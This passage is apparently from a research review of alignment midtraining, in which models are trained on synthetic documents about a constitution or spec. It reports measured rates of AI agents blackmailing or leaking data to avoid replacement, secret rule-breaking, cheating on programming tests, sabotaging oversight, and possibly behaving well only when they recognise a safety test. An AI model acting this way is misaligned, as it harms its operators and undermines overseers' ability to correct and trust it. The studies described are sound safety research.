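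The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, whichever style of document the team used. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

Documents may work better because a model learns most of its facts from them in pretraining, so it is used to treating them as information about the world. Chat training mostly teaches it how to use what it has learned. When a chat shows the assistant stating unfamiliar facts about itself, the model could learn either that the facts are true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. Kutasov and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and say they do not fully understand why documents work better.

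A rephrased article is also an odd answer to a question, so the comparison may understate how much a model can learn from good chat data. The advice conversations in the previous section changed the model's behaviour with only 3 million tokens. The results favour documents for teaching facts about the constitution but give little evidence about which format changes behaviour more.

Documents may have other advantages. They can develop an argument at length without switching between speakers. A story can explain why a character makes a decision, so the training data can include reasons without training the model on its own private reasoning. Google DeepMind adds that documents can show what good behaviour looks like without teaching the model the phrasing habits of synthetic chats.

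### Blackmail after training on documents

The Anthropic team first used 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target the honeypots, but they significantly lowered the misalignment rate. The team then scaled up to a varied collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, which cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

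These figures are not comparable with the fall from 22% to about 1% for the advice data. The advice-data experiments started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results across three honeypots. The document experiments started from a pretrained model, gave it only general chat training afterwards, and measured only blackmail.

Some of the stories portrayed good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

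They also checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with constitutional documents, and then trained all four in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with documents kept their advantage. This is a favourable case, because the later training rewarded the behaviour the documents described.

### Two readings of the same fine-tuning data

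Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one principle, and documents can influence which one the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with preferences about cheese. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Model spec midtraining (MSM) trains a model on synthetic documents about its spec before fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour.

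The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A model could generalize from these chats to a preference for affordable things, for American things, or only for those cheeses. The team wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

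The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the chats never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given the documents and general instruction training but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the documents and the chats both contributed.

To address a gap to the target, FAC Synthesis adds examples of what is missing, whereas MSM is meant to control how the model generalizes from the examples it already has.

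### Safer agents with less fine-tuning data

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tested the method on email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. For this experiment the team wrote a spec on self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations without tools.

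The comparison method was the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on answers that include written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5 32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. Adding documents helped much more for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, where conversations with reasoning already removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour. The documents addressed the motive that the test provokes without describing the test itself, so the results do not show that a spec on other subjects would work as well.

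The team also varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These ratios count only the conversations, not the added documents.

When trained on enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without documents as with them. Both versions approached zero misbehaviour, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them. Li, Wichers and colleagues conclude that documents may add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

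They also used the method to compare specs. Explaining the values behind five rules, or dividing the rules into more detailed ones, reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. Explanations made little difference in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where the reason given for the other rules was loyalty to America. A rule against harm may need a better reason than that, but neither study tested this.

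### Documents added during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

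The test contains 4,174 scenarios, each a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. The team generated documents for 2,671 of them, nearly 3,000 per scenario for each kind of behaviour, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
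| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model saw few examples of AIs in such situations. The model also improved on scenarios without matching documents, which shows that it had learned more than a set of answers. But those scenarios have the same format and cover similar risks. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows only a weak preference for either action.

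Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of the scenarios with matching documents, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did so in 9%. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress.

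They also tested adding the documents at different points in training. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents were present throughout, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the final 1% of training before fine-tuning. Adding them late used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating pretraining.

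### A larger model with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging test of the same documents. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on no documents. All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

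On the two-option scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three scored much higher, which left less room for improvement. The differences were smaller still on scenarios without matching documents.

Seven chat tests covered deception, harmful advice, sabotage of oversight and other behaviour. The two kinds of document gave similar results on five of them. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse on blackmail than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly in agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

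Models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than the model trained without documents in every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the subject of alignment may matter more than the behaviour in the stories. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AIs helped after post-training.

In Anthropic's first story experiment, the comparison model was trained on no documents, so some of the fall in misbehaviour could come from any text about AI and ethics. Kutasov and colleagues compared the later stories about mental health with training on the other documents alone, but the stories also added text, and no version portrayed badly behaved AIs. A control model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs would help separate the effect of how the stories portray AIs from the effect of adding text about AI and ethics. The cheese experiment is stronger in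 this respect because both models were trained on documents that differed only in content.

### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when the later data do not fully support the documents. They invented a world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one of the two approaches, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 crew assignments.

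In the first version, every assignment was correct under both the charter and profit-seeking. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and it followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that followed profit against the charter lowered that rate to 13%. In the reverse experiment, profit-seeking fell less, from 92% to 46%.

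A calculation helps explain why even a few conflicting examples matter. Suppose the documents leave the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and each motive leads to the choice it favours 90% of the time. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments are equally likely under either motive, so they do not change the odds. Each conflicting assignment is nine times as likely under the profit motive, so one makes the odds even and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of profit.

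Gradient descent does not calculate odds in this way, but the same reasoning applies to the loss. Only the conflicting examples distinguish the motives, and a model that always followed the charter would get all of them wrong. The documents determined which motive the model learned when the original fine-tuning data did not favor either, but the new data favors the wrong one. This is a practical problem because a developer cannot easily check a large fine-tuning set for a few examples that reward the wrong motive.

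The team also tested rules that appear only in the documents. The fine-tuning examples in this experiment required only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed the two clauses in use. In a second setting, a fictional version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models follow the remaining rules less often.

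These results bear on the main reason for using documents in safety training, which is to influence behaviour in situations that developers cannot demonstrate. But the settings are artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. An arbitrary rule about crews or semicolons may also be harder for a model to extend than a value it already understands.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In Gemma 4 26B, charter documents made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* studied a harder case, in which reinforcement learning rewarded models for breaking a constitution they had learned from documents, chats and earlier reinforcement learning. The models learned to break the rules in the rewarded tasks, though some effects of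 their earlier training persisted in other kinds of task.

### Knowing the principles without following them

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, followed by chats that show the traits. To measure the model's knowledge of the traits, the researchers asked it abstract questions, such as which values are important, and scored how well each point in the answer matched a trait. Documents taught this knowledge much better than chats alone. But the first models trained on documents could state the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, and behaviour improved only after further work on the method.

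Across many versions of Anthropic's document set, models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less. But the versions differed in size and content, so larger or better sets could have improved knowledge and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with Claude. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

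Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models believe facts implanted by synthetic documents. Baines and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the method can implant beliefs, but add that models may learn the content imperfectly, for instance when the documents contain negations. Documents that describe what an AI should not do therefore carry this risk.

A model can also keep a belief without acting on it. After fine-tuning with 2% conflicting examples, the charter-trained model mostly chose profit, but in conversation it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In the experiments with reasoning, models sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheaper crew. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would not notice the change.

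### Effects on other abilities

DeepMind's researchers spent many weeks training on documents without a positive result, and their early attempts often severely damaged the model's capabilities, including its ability to call tools. The team suspects that part of the problem was starting from a chat-trained model, because the documents then overwrote its conversational skills. In the final results, capability scores were mostly unchanged, and training on documents improved scores on most of the safety tests, while training on chats about the traits improved scores on all of them.

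Along the way, the researchers began planning what each document would show, and how and why it would show it, before writing it. They also began using a trait description that explained how to weigh one trait against another. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

Other studies found smaller losses. Tice and colleagues found that documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Some individual scores fell further, with accuracy on a test of physical common sense dropping from 66% to 55% when documents were included throughout pretraining. They trained each model once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, scores for science knowledge and instruction following fell after the document stage and mostly recovered during the later stages.

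### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the method.

| Study | Documents | Added to | Later training | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | A pretrained model | General chats, then harmlessness training in one experiment | Blackmail and other honeypots |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Discussions of a model spec | Chat-trained Qwen models | Conversations that follow the spec | Honeypots for email agents |
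| Tice and colleagues | AIs facing high-stakes choices | A model in pretraining or just after it | Chats and preference pairs, some about safety | Two-option scenarios |
| OpenAI | The same | A pretrained model | Reasoning training without safety data | Scenarios, chat and agentic tests |
| Google DeepMind | Descriptions of Gemini's traits | A chat-trained model at first, later a pretrained one | General chats and chats about the traits | Delusions, agentic tests, simulated audits |
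| Baines and colleagues | A charter for a fictional world | A pretrained model | Instructions, then task examples | Choices between charter and profit |

The results disagree partly because the teams used different tests. OpenAI found an effect on the two-option scenarios and on blackmail, the test closest to those that Anthropic and Li, Wichers and colleagues used. The effect was missing mainly in tests of other behaviour, including cheating on programming tasks. No team has run OpenAI's full set of tests on models trained on the constitutional documents, which would show whether the documents' benefits extend beyond blackmail.

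Later training is another likely cause. Li, Wichers and colleagues got their large reductions only when the documents were followed by conversations that showed the same principles in use. OpenAI did not train its models on such conversations, and its reinforcement learning was on mathematics and code. The charter's weaker effect after reinforcement learning also supports this explanation. But the constitutional documents reduced blackmail to 19% with only general chats afterwards, so matching conversations are not always necessary. An obvious next experiment is to repeat OpenAI's study with safety training included.

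The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used scenarios about many fictional AIs, while the Anthropic documents explain principles and apply them to Claude by name. A model could learn how AIs in stories behave without connecting this to itself. OpenAI says it did not try documents about a model's own spec. Content cannot be the whole explanation, because the charter documents also set out principles, and a small amount of conflicting data still outweighed them.

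The amount of text is a less promising explanation for why some experiments succeeded and others failed. OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li, Wichers and colleagues, and Baines and colleagues found that conflicting examples still had a strong effect with up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining. The stage at which the documents were added doesn't clearly explain the difference either. Late documents worked nearly as well as early ones in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the Qwen models benefited even though they had already had chat training. OpenAI notes that the effects of earlier documents might survive reinforcement learning better, but the smaller study could not test this because it used no reinforcement learning.

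Mixing in ordinary text could have affected the results. OpenAI trained on the documents alone, while Baines and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary text, as did Tice and colleagues in their latest insertion. The work on traces of narrow fine-tuning suggests that training on unmixed documents makes a model represent their topic all the time. That might explain why stories about good and bad AIs had similar effects in OpenAI's chat tests, but nobody has compared mixed and unmixed versions of these documents under the same later training.

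Documents about AIs in dangerous situations could teach a model to recognise safety tests, and it might then behave well because the situation looks like a test. This uncertainty applies to all of the safety results. OpenAI raises the possibility but did not measure it.
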